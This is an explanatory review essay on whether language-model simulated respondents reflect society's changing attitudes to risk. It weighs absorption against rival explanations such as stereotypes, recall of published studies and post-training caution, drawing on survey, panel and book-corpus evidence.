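# Do simulated people in language models reflect society's changing attitudes to risk, or repeat stereotypes?

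## The claim, its rivals and what each predicts

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. In the 2020s social scientists began to use these models as stand-ins for people, called simulated respondents. The researcher describes a person in the prompt (the text that goes into the model), adds a survey question or a choice between gambles, and records the output as that person's answer. Much of this work is about risk attitude, which is how willing a person is to accept a chance of loss or harm for a possible gain. Simulated respondents are often more cautious than the people they stand for, and sometimes bolder.

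One possible explanation, the absorption claim, is that society's risk norms changed over the years and the model learned the change from books and web pages that reflected it. Risk norms are people's shared views of how much risk is acceptable or admirable in a given kind of situation.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, took lottery choices that people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing had made in four separate surveys, and asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, to answer the same questions in the role of each respondent. In Sydney, 64 people made nine choices between a gamble and a sure sum. One gamble, with equal chances of paying 20 or 0.5, appeared three times, against sure sums of 8, 6 and 4. Song and colleagues fitted a standard economic formula to the choices, U(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r), where x is the payoff, U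 is its value to the chooser, and r measures caution. An r of zero means indifference to risk, and a higher r means more caution. In Sydney, r was 0.420 for the people and 1.387 for GPT-4o's simulations of them. At those values, the person would accept as little as about 7.3 for certain instead of the gamble, and the simulated respondent as little as about 1.7. In Hong Kong, with 997 respondents, r was 0.765 for the people and 1.620 for GPT-4o.

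A gap between a model and an older survey is not enough to show that the model absorbed a change in society's attitudes. People may have grown warier since these surveys, and GPT-4o may have picked this up from newer text, but Song and colleagues instead attribute the gap to a bias in the models towards conservative choices. Their result for o1-mini also counts against the idea that GPT-4o absorbed a social change. In the role of the same people in Hong Kong, o1-mini scored 0.509, bolder than the real respondents. Two models from one company probably learned from much the same text, and a social change recorded in that text should not push one of them above the human figure and the other below it. Something else could have lowered o1-mini's score, though, so this result does not rule out absorption.

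### How a text predictor comes to answer as a person

Developers build a modern model in two stages. First they train it on text, commonly tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to whatever token actually came next. This stage produces a base model. Neuman and Coleman (2026), in *The Third Ambition*, call the trained model a "condensate" of human symbolic behaviour and distinguish it from its output, the answers a researcher draws from it with particular prompts. Researchers can observe only the output, and a small change of wording can alter it. The training text contains little or nothing from after a date known as the training cutoff, and Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, points out that a model cannot reflect shifts in attitude after that date. Lin adds that online text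 over-represents recent years, so the immediate past may crowd out earlier periods.

A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers add a second stage, post-training, to turn it into a helpful and cautious assistant. They train it on sample questions with good answers, then use human ratings of its outputs to reward some kinds of response over others. Neuman and Coleman describe this stage as a "normative control layer" that adds present-day values to the model's behaviour, sometimes overriding what the original training text contained. Nearly all the simulated respondents in the risk literature come from post-trained models.

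The persona prompt is the part of the prompt that specifies who the simulated respondent is. Song and colleagues told the model to portray a person of a given age, gender, city, country, education and monthly income. Adding a persona changes the model's answer probabilities from P(answer | question) to P(answer | persona, question). *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* explains that the "backstory" in the prompt makes some outputs more likely than others. If the persona is a 68-year-old woman with a modest income, the probabilities move towards whatever tended to follow such descriptions in the training text. By running many personas, researchers get a response distribution, the share of the simulated population choosing each answer, which they can compare with the real one.

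A model given a description of a person may repeat what usually followed such descriptions in its training text, which need not match what such people do. Panda (2026), in *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, calls this "distributional mimicry" and gives an example from chart reading. A persona who reads charts badly may come out sounding poorly educated because the training text associates the two, although skill with charts is only weakly linked to schooling. A richer description does not guarantee a better answer either. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, built personas from eight attributes of American respondents to the World Values Survey and found no clear overall gain over leaving the persona out.

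Some researchers write the risk attitude itself into the persona. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) warns against treating the result as a measurement. In its experiment, the human players completed a paid task that measured their attitude to risk before the game began, while the model received its "risk persona" as an instruction in every prompt.

### Three things that "carrying" a changed norm can mean

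In its weakest sense, the claim means only that simulated respondents' answers agree with a current survey of attitudes to risk. They could agree by chance. If post-training made a model cautious and the public happened to grow cautious over the same years, the model's answers would match the survey even though the two changes were unrelated.

Researchers can also easily mistake a general human tendency for a current attitude. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had GPT-4o answer as the original participants in three foreign-policy experiments. In one of them, both the people and the simulated respondents were more willing to choose the risky response to an epidemic when its outcomes were described as lives lost rather than lives saved. This is a success for the method, but a framing effect that held in 1980 and still holds now doesn't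 show whether the model reflects any change in attitudes since then.

In a more demanding sense, a model reflects changing attitudes if it can reproduce those of different dates. Asked to answer as a person living in 1985 and then as one living in 2015, it would give two response distributions that resemble the surveys of those years. To do this, the model has to keep periods apart. Neuman and Coleman report that models do give systematically different answers when a prompt restricts them to one culture or period. They explain that the restriction is loose because training blends all the text together, leaving no separate store for the 1980s that a prompt could select. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave a present-day model samples of period prose and found that its output still did not fit the style of the period. This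 finding concerns style rather than attitudes, but there is little reason to expect models to reproduce attitudes more accurately.

The absorption claim is about causes. It holds that simulated respondents take risks as they do *because* the training text recorded a change in society's risk norms, and that their answers would be different if it had not. Neither kind of agreement with people can settle whether the claim is true. A model might reproduce the 1985 and 2015 surveys because its training text included a table of the results, which would not mean it had absorbed a norm. A model might also have absorbed the new norm but show no sign of it because post-training suppressed it in the answers.

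### Who makes the claim

*Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, a 2024 opinion piece by Varnum, Baumard and colleagues in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, is the closest thing to a founding statement of the claim. They propose using historically bounded models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes them as saying that the answers of such "faux individuals" could, in principle, "reflect the psychology of past societies".

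Michael Varnum, a social psychologist at Arizona State University, explained the reasoning in an interview for Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*. Current models resemble people in Western and English-speaking countries more than people elsewhere, as one would expect if most of their training text comes from those countries. A model trained on different text should then reflect the outlook of the people who wrote it. Varnum called the idea "kind of speculative" and said that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet tested such models with modern experiments or surveys. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explicitly include norms in the proposal, writing that a model of this kind encodes the "cultural, psychological, and normative patterns" of a past society.

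All this concerns culture in general and models that researchers would build for the purpose, so applying it to GPT-4o's choices between lotteries is a big extrapolation. An ordinary commercial model learned from text of every period at once, so it absorbed both the old norm and the new one. The claim needs a further reason why the model's choices would follow the new norm.

Papers on risk mostly mention absorption only in passing. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models penalise unfair offers and show loss aversion, though less strongly than people do. Its conclusion describes these tendencies as "inherited from human language data", but the paper reports no test of this. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) write in the literature review of *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities* that models mirror "human evolutionary legacies",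 which if anything suggests an origin other than recent social change. No published work seems to argue at length that simulated respondents are cautious because risk norms changed and models learned the change from text, so the claim is untested rather than disproved.

*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* objects to all such claims. It argues that a historical model captures the surviving archive, with its biases of literacy, genre and preservation, and not the minds of a population. It sorts claims by how much they assert, from claims about texts to claims about public discourse to claims about populations. Varnum concedes much of this in the interview, since for most of history few people could write. The absorption claim should therefore be narrower. People could have changed how they wrote about risk without changing how they behaved, and a model trained on their text would then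 reflect only the change in writing.

### Four rivals

On the stereotype explanation, the model applies a fixed, simplified picture of a group that does not follow changes in the real group. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which two models classified each persona as a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse investor. They tended to label men risk-loving and women risk-averse, and the risk-averse share rose with age. Economists have reported the same average differences among real people, so the result is consistent with a stereotype, a memory of the economics literature or an accurate picture of people. The gender pattern also varies between models. Mazyaki and colleagues found more caution under a female persona in Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and DeepSeek Reasoner, signs of the reverse in Grok-3, and almost no sensitivity to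 gender in OpenAI's models. If models all learn the same stereotype from the web, some of them suppress or reverse it.

A remembered trend is a general story of social change, such as "people became more cautious", which a model applies without information about when or where it held. A model doing this would give bolder answers when told that the year is 1970 and more careful ones when told that it is 2020. This rival is easy to overlook because the same pattern can look like absorption. But a model needs only one sentence of popular history to produce it, and present-day models have plenty to draw on. Göttlich and colleagues stress that such models cannot exclude what they learned about later years, and that no prompt fully removes this hindsight.

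Recall of published studies is a simpler explanation. Psychologists and economists reuse their tasks and publish the results. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), an early attempt to rerun classic experiments on models, acknowledges that the models' training data "almost certainly" included descriptions of those experiments. This is a serious problem for risk research. Mazyaki and colleagues used the ten-question lottery task that Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002, in which the safer option pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The Nanjing survey in Song and colleagues' data uses the same four numbers. Recall can also produce answers unlike those people give. Many of the models that Mazyaki and colleagues tested switched to the riskier option at the fifth question, where its expected value first exceeds that of the safer one,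 and gave expected value as the reason. This is the textbook solution, but most people in such experiments keep choosing the safer option for longer.

Another possible explanation is caution from post-training. Developers reward assistants for being careful, and this may carry over to choices between lotteries that have nothing to do with safety. There is fair circumstantial evidence for this. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) finds a marked tendency towards risk aversion across 30 models and examines whether training for ethical behaviour deepens it. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) compares 29 models with 547 people and finds the models slightly more risk-averse and less varied, with scores that cluster loosely by developer. The clustering may point to post-training because each company does its own, while Neuman and Coleman think it highly likely that most models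 learn from basically the same text.

Song and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of whether a model adds the same caution to everyone it simulates. Their Sydney and Hong Kong tests used the same nine lotteries, except that the stakes differed a hundredfold, which does not affect *r*. GPT-4o's figure was higher than the human one by 0.97 in Sydney and 0.86 in Hong Kong. We would expect such similar gaps in two quite different cities if the model were adding a general caution. But o1-mini's figure was 0.22 above the human one in Sydney and 0.26 below it in Hong Kong, so whatever affects GPT-4o does not apply to all post-trained models. Zhu and colleagues, who ran 14 models on their tasks without personas, are right to say that tracing differences between models to training or alignment would take a design that isolates those features.

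### Is a stereotype not also something learned from text?

A stereotype, a remembered trend and a published result can all come from a model's training data. The claim that "the model absorbed the norm" therefore has to differ from the claim that "the model memorised a stereotype" in more than the source of the answer. Otherwise, both would describe the same process, one with approval and the other with disapproval.

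The explanations differ in what the model's answer depends on. Here *r*(g, t) is the real caution of group g at date t. Under absorption, the model's figure for the group follows *r*(g, t) as t changes, at least for the period the text records. Under the stereotype explanation, the figure is some *s*(g) that doesn't depend on the date, so older women are timid in 1960, in 1990 and in 2020. Under a remembered trend, the figure changes with t, but only in one direction and in the same way for every group. Caution from post-training adds a roughly constant amount to whatever the figure was before. Under recall, the model reproduces *r*(g, t) only for tasks and dates with published results.

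The useful cases are therefore groups whose attitudes to risk changed while their reputations stayed the same. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* suggests a similar test. Researchers would simulate an experiment in which two groups performed equally well despite a strong stereotype against one of them, and check whether the simulated groups also perform equally well.

The objection still has some force, because stereotypes change too. If the stereotype of a group changed in step with the group's actual attitudes, a model that had learned only the stereotype would give the right average at every date, and comparing averages could not reveal this. The remaining clue would be the spread of attitudes, since a real group contains bold and timid members in some proportion and a stereotype describes only a typical member. If the model also got that spread right, it would no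 longer make sense to say it was repeating a stereotype.

### What each account predicts

| Observation | Absorption | Fixed stereotype | Remembered trend | Recall of published studies | Caution from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of group differences | Close to the real gap at that date | Larger than the real gap, and the same at every date | No special prediction; all groups shift together | Equal to the published gap, on published tasks | About the real gap, or smaller if everyone bunches at the cautious end |
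| Variety within groups | Close to people's own, as far as text preserved it | Too little | No special prediction | Too little, if the model recalls only averages | Too little |
| Response to a named year | Follows the surveys of that year | Hardly any | Steady drift in one direction, in any country | Good for well-known surveys, poor between them | The same surplus of caution in every year |
| Reversal of a trend | Turns where people turned | No turn | Carries on past the turn | Turns only if the reversal was published | Adds no turn of its own |
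| Changes after the training cutoff | Missed | Missed | Right if the trend went on, wrong if it stopped | Missed | Missed, except by coincidence |
| Replacement of the training text | Answers move to the norms of the new text | Answers move only if the new text pictures the group differently | Drift vanishes if the new text lacks the story | Accuracy falls once the studies are gone | Surplus stays if post-training stays the same |

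Some rows distinguish between the accounts better than others. Almost every account predicts that the model will miss changes after its cutoff, so a miss there is weak evidence for any of them, and the row is useful mainly for detecting a model that extends a remembered trend into years it never saw. Reversals are much more informative. If people grew more cautious for twenty years and then less so, only absorption and recall can explain a model that reproduces both changes, and an unpublished task will distinguish between those two. Replacing the training text comes closest to testing the causal claim directly. It is also the most expensive test, and even a positive result needs careful interpretation, because a library from 1910 contains the stereotypes of 1910 along with its norms.

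Several of these accounts may be true of the same model. GPT-4o could have absorbed a real change, exaggerated the difference between men and women, and then been made more cautious, and its single figure of 1.387 for Sydney would combine all three effects. An investigator has to separate them. In every row of the table except the last, this means comparing the model with people at a known date, which requires a record of how cautious people actually were at that time.

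## Establishing that people's attitudes to risk changed, and that text recorded it

### Caution after crashes

Customers of a large Italian bank became much more cautious about financial risk between 2007 and 2009. *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) uses a survey of 1,686 customers from the summer of 2007, before the financial crisis, and a follow-up in June 2009, when the same company interviewed 666 of them again. Both times, interviewers asked customers how much financial risk they were willing to take and gave them four possible answers. The share choosing the most cautious answer, a low return with no risk, rose from 16% to 43%.

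The interviewers also described a game with two doors, with 10,000 euros behind one and nothing behind the other. Customers could take a guaranteed sum instead of playing, and the interviewers raised that sum until they accepted. The gamble is worth 5,000 euros on average, and the risk premium is the difference between 5,000 euros and the sum accepted. This premium rose from 1,000 euros in 2007 to 2,500 in 2009, so customers who would earlier have held out for 4,000 euros were accepting 2,500.

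These answers correspond to an *r* of about 0.24 in 2007 and 0.50 in 2009, a rise of 0.26, in the formula that Song and colleagues fitted to lottery choices. GPT-4o was more cautious than the people it simulated by more than three times that amount in both Sydney and Hong Kong. The comparison is rough, because estimates of *r* depend on the gamble. Still, if absorption alone explained the gap, society's attitudes would have had to change much more than these investors' attitudes did in the worst financial crisis for eighty years.

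Guiso and colleagues examined whether the customers had become more cautious simply because they were poorer or less secure. The risk premium rose more among those with exceptionally large losses, but caution also rose substantially among people who had lost nothing. It rose as much among pensioners and public employees, whose incomes were fairly safe, as among everyone else. Fear is another possible explanation. In a laboratory experiment, students who had watched five minutes of torture from the horror film *Hostel* had a risk premium 27% higher than students who had not, and the whole effect came from those who dislike horror films. If fear also made the Italian customers more cautious, their risk attitudes changed without any change in the risk norm, since a frightened investor can still believe that sensible people own shares.

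Some changes are much briefer. The 2025 update of *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) measured the risk aversion of 2,266 people daily during 2020 and found that it moved with national COVID-19 hospitalisations, though averages over whole survey waves appeared stable. Someone with only two surveys could therefore miss a real change or mistake a temporary one for a lasting one.

The best-known evidence that economic experiences affect people's attitudes to risk for decades comes from Malmendier and Nagel's *Depression Babies*. They used the Survey of Consumer Finances, which has recorded American households' investments since the 1960s. For each household, they calculated the average real return on US shares since the birth of its head, and estimated from the data how much weight to give recent years. Households that had lived through better returns said they were more willing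 to take financial risk. They were also more likely to own shares, and those that did put more of their money into them.

Malmendier and Nagel illustrate the size of the effect with the 2008 crash, when US stocks lost about 36% in real terms. They estimate that the crash should lower the proportion of 30-year-olds who own stocks by about 6 percentage points, from about 20%, and the proportion of 60-year-olds by only about 3, because they have lived through more good years that offset the bad one. The weight of the 2008 return also shrinks over time, from 6.7% of the weighted experience of someone aged 30 in 2009 to 3.8% when that person is 40 and 1.7% at 60.

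It is less clear that these people differ in risk attitude. According to the published abstract of *Depression Babies*, people who have experienced poor returns are also more pessimistic about future returns. Someone who expects low returns from shares will avoid them even if willing to take risks, and Malmendier and Nagel do not try to separate the effect of expectations from that of risk attitude. The effect may not be universal either. In *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, Cordes and Dierkes (2017) found that economic growth over a person's lifetime predicted share ownership among people raised in West Germany, but this did not hold for everyone in their study.

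Malmendier and Nagel show that generations differ in their attitudes to risk, and why. Their method poses a further difficulty for the absorption claim, because it removes whatever all households had in common in a given year to isolate the effect of personal experience. This makes their result more convincing, but it also means that they would not detect a shift in the whole society's risk norms.

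### Age, period and cohort

Three things can make people's answers differ between surveys. People may become more cautious as they get older (an age effect). Everyone may become more cautious over the same years (a period effect), which is what a changing risk norm would usually produce. Or people born at different times may differ throughout their lives (a cohort effect). These effects are hard to separate because a person's birth year equals the survey year minus their age.

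Suppose researchers ask people aged 30 and 60 to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, once in 1990 and once in 2020, and get these averages:

| | 1990 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 6.0 (born 1960) | 6.0 (born 1990) |
| Aged 60 | 4.5 (born 1930) | 4.5 (born 1960) |

These numbers fit two explanations. The more obvious one is that people lose 0.05 points with each year of age and nothing else changes. The other is that age has no effect, but each year's newborns are 0.05 points bolder than the previous year's, while the whole population becomes 0.05 points more cautious each year. Someone born in 1990 then starts 1.5 points bolder than someone born in 1960, but thirty years of growing caution cancel the difference, so the two score the same at the same age. The risk norm is constant under the first explanation, but under the second it falls by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale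 over those thirty years.

More data of the same kind would not separate the effects of age, survey year and birth year. If willingness is *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year, leaving out the constant, then it also equals (*a* + *p*) × age + (*p* + *c*) × birth year, because survey year is birth year plus age. We can estimate the two sums from surveys, here −0.05 and 0, but not *a*, *p* and *c* separately. Following the same individuals does not solve the problem either. Willingness among people born in 1960 fell from 6.0 to 4.5 over thirty years, and their ageing, the changing times or both could explain the fall.

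Only steady trends are ambiguous in this way. If every age group drops sharply in one year and recovers three years later, ageing cannot be the reason, because it does not reverse. Sudden changes and reversals are therefore much better evidence of a period effect than a long, steady trend.

Researchers have to add an assumption to interpret a slope. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course*, studied two large panels, which survey the same people repeatedly. In the Netherlands, respondents rated six statements about financial risk every year from 1993 to 2011, giving 35,173 usable sets of answers. In Germany, respondents rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 in six years between 2004 and 2011, giving 120,837 usable answers. They assumed that the calendar year affects risk attitudes only through the business cycle, so they replaced it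 with the economic growth rate, which rises and falls instead of following a straight line.

On that assumption, willingness to take risks falls by about 0.023 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) with each year of age. Over ten years it falls by about 0.23, roughly half the gap between men and women. The decline is close to linear until about age 65 and then flattens.

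The assumption rules out the kind of change that the absorption claim depends on. If the Dutch had grown steadily more cautious since 1993 for reasons unrelated to economic growth, this method would attribute that change to ageing. Dohmen and colleagues also ran a version that estimates a separate effect for each survey year and assumes instead that generations differ according to the inflation rate when they were 18. Willingness to take risks still fell with age, which makes ageing the more likely explanation. However, they acknowledge that it is hard to know at what age economic conditions affect a generation.

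If ageing is the explanation, a country can become more cautious without any change in its norms. The median age in the Netherlands rose by ten years in three decades, which by these estimates would lower average willingness to take risks by 0.23 standard deviations. A model could correctly learn from text that the Dutch had become more cautious on average, even though 40-year-olds there were as willing to take risks as before. Researchers who state an age in the persona prompt should therefore compare the model's answers with those of people that age, not with the national average.

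### Did particular groups change?

Worldwide surveys show attitudes to risk becoming more similar between countries, rather than a simple movement towards caution. *Have Preferences Become More Similar Worldwide?* (Kotschy and Sunde, 2024) combined a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in 2012 with the World Values Survey, which covered 380,000 people in 107 countries and territories between 1981 and 2022. In the raw data, people born later are more willing to take risks, but they are also younger, so age alone may explain the difference. After adjusting for age, Kotschy and Sunde found that countries' attitudes to risk differ less among people born later, while the spread of attitudes within each country stayed about the same.

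Men's and women's attitudes to risk may also have become more similar. *Sex differences in personality traits are shrinking among younger generations* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Kotschy and Sunde compared people born in the 1950s with people born in the 1980s. Averaged over patience, risk-taking, trust and concern for others, the gap between the sexes was 21.6% smaller in the younger group. The gap in risk-taking shrank, though not necessarily by the same amount. The gaps also narrowed faster in poorer and less gender-equal countries than in rich Western ones.

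This change could help to test the stereotype explanation, because the belief that women are more cautious than men is much older than the people in the study. A model that had absorbed the change would give a smaller gap between male and female personas born in 1985 than between those born in 1955, at the same age. But the human evidence again depends on the assumption that men and women in a country age in similar ways. Sunde told Dolan that reading the result as a difference between generations ultimately rests on "plausibility arguments".

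The size of the gap between men and women also depends on the task. In *Price risk aversion vs payoff risk aversion*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2025) analysed choices by 88 students at an American university. When the payoff was uncertain, the women were more cautious, with an average *r* of 0.694 against 0.523 for the men. When the students bought goods at an uncertain price and resold them at a fixed one, the men were more cautious, with an average of 0.755 against 0.646 for the women, although most tests showed no reliable difference. The sample is small, but a researcher who compares a model's choices on one task with people's choices on another could easily mistake the effect of the task for a social change.

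Among teenagers, the large changes are in behaviour. In the US government's Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the share of high-school students who had smoked a cigarette in the previous month rose from about 28% in 1991 to 36% in 1997, then fell to 6% by 2019. By then, however, about a third had used an e-cigarette in the previous month. Prices, laws and new substitutes can all change what teenagers do without changing their willingness to take risks, so the fall in smoking does not by itself show that they became more cautious.

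### Is there one attitude to change?

Psychologists disagree about whether a person has a single risk attitude. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, used 39 measures of risk-taking and found evidence of a general and stable factor behind them. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, analysed 358 measures and 579,114 respondents, and are more doubtful. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, on a scale where 1 means they rank people identically and 0 means they are unrelated.

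Findings about attitudes to risk depend heavily on how researchers measure them. When people describe their own willingness to take risks, their answers to different questions agree moderately well, with a correlation of 0.41. Those answers barely correlate with choices in gambling tasks, at about 0.1 or less. The gambling tasks are also unreliable. Bagaïni and colleagues estimate their reliability at 0.25, compared with 0.61 for self-descriptions, where reliability is the share of the differences between people that is not random error. This matters because many experiments on simulated respondents use lotteries. Schneider and Sutter (2026) also point out in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* that measured caution has a mixed record of predicting what people do outside the laboratory.

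None of this rules out a change across society. Bagaïni and colleagues measured whether people keep their place in the order from boldest to most timid. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the order would not change and the attitude would look perfectly stable. Weakly related measures can also shift together. The Italian customers' answers about investment and their choices in the door game had a correlation of only 0.12 in 2007, yet both moved strongly towards caution by 2009. But the low correlations do mean that findings about one kind of risk can't be freely applied to another. A change in attitudes to shares in 2009 can be used to judge a model's answers about shares, but it is little evidence of how a simulated teenager should feel about motorcycles.

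### What books recorded

The absorption claim also requires that the change left traces in text. The most thorough study of how writing about risk has changed is *A brief history of risk* (Li, Hills and Hertwig, 2020). Li and colleagues traced the word "risk" through Google's collection of more than 8 million scanned books, which ends in 2008. They used Google's published counts of short word sequences to examine which words appeared each year in five-word sequences that began or ended with "risk". They checked parts of the analysis against 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, and against a 400-million-word collection of American English that keeps a steady balance between fiction and other kinds of writing.

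The word "risk" became about four times as common between the 1950s and the 2000s, with most of the rise after 1970. The increases were similar in French, German, Italian and Spanish books. Over the past two centuries, "danger" and "fear" became steadily rarer and "hazard" stayed about as rare, so writers did not simply turn to gloomier subjects.

The words found near "risk" also became more negative. Li and colleagues measured this by averaging present-day readers' ratings of how pleasant those words are, drawn from ratings of 13,915 words. In the early 1800s, the words near "risk" were more positive than those near "danger", "hazard", "fear" or "death". By the end of the twentieth century, they were more negative than those near "danger", "hazard" or "death".

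Li and colleagues identified 15 topics in the writing from 1850 to 2008 using a topic model, an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together. War dominated in the second half of the nineteenth century, and further war topics peaked around the two world wars and the Vietnam War. A topic that included nuclear risks peaked around 1985. Heart disease, cancer and other illnesses became the most prominent topics from the 1970s and still were when the data ended. In the balanced American collection, the words most closely associated with "risk" in 1820 included "danger" and "expense", whereas by 2000 they included "cancer" and "diabetes".

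Text can also record a reversal. Two topics about HIV and AIDS appeared within two years of the first American diagnosis in 1981, peaked around 1995, as did yearly deaths in the United States, and declined after 2000. A model trained on dated text could have learned when Americans wrote most about AIDS as a risk.

### Why more talk of risk need not mean more caution

Li and colleagues measured what people wrote about, not how willing they were to take risks. A doctor who writes that smoking is a "risk factor" for cancer is using a term that hardly existed in 1900, but isn't necessarily more timid than a doctor of that time. Li and colleagues found that "risk" had moved towards words such as "prevention" and "prevalence", which are used to discuss measuring and reducing harm. People who can measure and reduce a danger may well accept more of it. For example, a driver with a seat belt and insurance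 may take a trip that would once have seemed reckless.

Some of the change may come from the growing share of academic writing, much of it medical, in Google's books. Li and colleagues also found the rise in frequency and the change of meaning in the balanced American collection, so academic writing cannot explain those. They did not report the same check for their finding that the words near "risk" became more negative. Medical writing puts "risk" next to "mortality" and "cancer", which readers rate as unpleasant, so it could produce much of that result without anyone's attitude changing.

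Writing can also become more negative as information passes from person to person. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Jagiello and Hills in which one person read a balanced account of nuclear power and told a second person about it, who told a third, and so on. The retellings gradually left out the benefits but kept the dangers. A collection of retold stories would exaggerate dangers in the same way, even if its readers' willingness to take risks never changed.

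The word "risk" has different associations in people's minds than in books. When researchers ask people today for the first word it brings to mind, popular answers include "danger", "game", "reward", "gamble", "chance" and "money", according to a caption in the study. Several of these are about winning, while the words that appear near "risk" in modern books are about illness and prevention. Li and colleagues think books may be the better guide to how people use the word, though they acknowledge that writers leave out what is too obvious to mention. A language model that learned about risk from how often words appear together would describe it in more medical and more wary terms than the people it imitates, even if the risks people accept had not changed.

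The evidence therefore does not yet show that text recorded people's changing attitudes to risk, as the absorption claim requires. Surveys show that some groups became more cautious at certain times, and books show that the word "risk" became more common and gained more negative associations. Li and colleagues did not compare their results with any survey of willingness to take risks, and their books end in 2008, before the Italian customers gave their second set of answers. The steady rise they found also looks quite different from the survey evidence, in which caution increases after a crash and then fades. It seems more like a trend that a model could memorize and repeat.

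### Choosing a benchmark

A good benchmark for simulated respondents needs the same question in the same words over many years, because new wording alone can change the answers. The Dutch panel used the same six statements in each of 19 years. The Italian interviews also kept the same wording, but they cover only two dates. The World Values Survey, which later tests of models also use, covers four decades. It measures risk-taking by how important people consider adventure and taking risks, which Kotschy and Sunde describe as an imperfect stand-in for measures that researchers have checked against real choices.

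The date of the change should be known from a source other than the survey, and attitudes have to be measured first before the change happens. Guiso and colleagues mention a study of online investors in England that began in September 2008. The investors took less risk over the following months, but their measured risk attitudes did not change. Guiso and colleagues suspect that the investors were already worried when the study began. The change also has to be large enough to detect. In the Dutch and German panels, willingness to take risks rises and falls with economic growth, but the correlations are only 0.05 and 0.12, so a model could miss these swings entirely and still match the averages well.

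The most valuable evidence would be a reversal between groups, and Malmendier and Nagel's comparison of generations comes close to showing one. In the 1960s, older Americans had lived through the Depression, while younger ones had known mostly good years in the stock market. After the recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s, the young had the worse experience, and their share ownership fell relative to that of the old. If a simulated population reflected this history, the difference between its young and old members would change in the same way.

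## Measuring how simulated people take risks

### Lotteries, questionnaires and repeated tasks

To compare simulated respondents with people, researchers have to measure the risk attitudes of both in the same way. They most often use a series of choices between lotteries. In one version, called a price list, respondents choose between a gamble and a sure sum that rises step by step, as in the Italian bank customers' game with two doors. The sum at which they stop gambling is what the gamble is worth to them.

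The formula that Song and colleagues fitted to such choices is called constant relative risk aversion, and economists often write its measure of caution as γ instead of *r*:

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

When γ = 0.5, the formula becomes u(x) = 2√x. In a gamble with an even chance of 100 or nothing, winning has a utility of 20 and losing has a utility of 0, so the average utility is 10. A sure sum c has the same utility when 2√c = 10, which gives c = 25. Someone with this γ would therefore prefer any sure sum above 25 to the gamble, even though the gamble pays 50 on average. That threshold would be 50 with γ = 0 and about 3 with γ = 0.8.

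"Constant" means that multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change which option a person prefers. At γ = 0.5, an even chance of 10,000 or nothing is worth a sure 2,500, and an even chance of 20,000 or nothing is worth a sure 5,000. The formula stops being useful when γ reaches 1 and a gamble can pay nothing, because getting nothing then counts as infinitely bad and any sure sum beats the gamble. GPT-4o's figure for Sydney could be above 1 only because the worst outcome in those lotteries was 0.5, not zero.

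Lotteries cover only financial risks. The DOSPERT (Domain-Specific Risk-Taking) questionnaire asks respondents how likely they are, on a scale from 1 to 7, to do 30 things such as take a skydiving class, have an affair or voice an unpopular opinion at work. Its questions were written for people, and a model may answer them as an AI assistant. When *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* asked Gemini 2.5 Pro about whitewater rafting, the model's answer was 1, with the explanation that its "core programming is based on safety and risk avoidance". A persona prompt may or may not prevent such answers. The questionnaire is also almost certainly in the models' training text.

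Other tasks let respondents learn about a risk from experience. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump earns the player more but may burst the balloon. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a foraging game with nine locations. The reward at location x is x², so it rises from 1 to 81. Predators attack more often at locations with higher rewards, and each attack subtracts 10. Players have to learn the chance of an attack over 120 rounds.

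Choices in such a game depend on what players have learned and how cautious they are, so Okada and colleagues estimated both together. They calculated the value of each location as V·(x²)^θ − (1−V)·10^θ, where V is the player's current estimate of the chance of escaping attack and θ is the player's risk attitude. A θ of 1 means indifference to risk, and lower values mean more caution, the reverse of γ. The top reward of 81 counts 8.1 times as much as the loss of 10 when θ is 1, but only 3.9 times as much when θ is 0.65.

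### Runs of a model are not people

The simplest way to get an answer from a model is to ask each simulated respondent for one choice, as a survey would. The choice is partly random, because the model scores each possible answer, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one answer. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that economists use the same rule to describe noisy human choice. If the scores of two answers differ by d, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/τ)), where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

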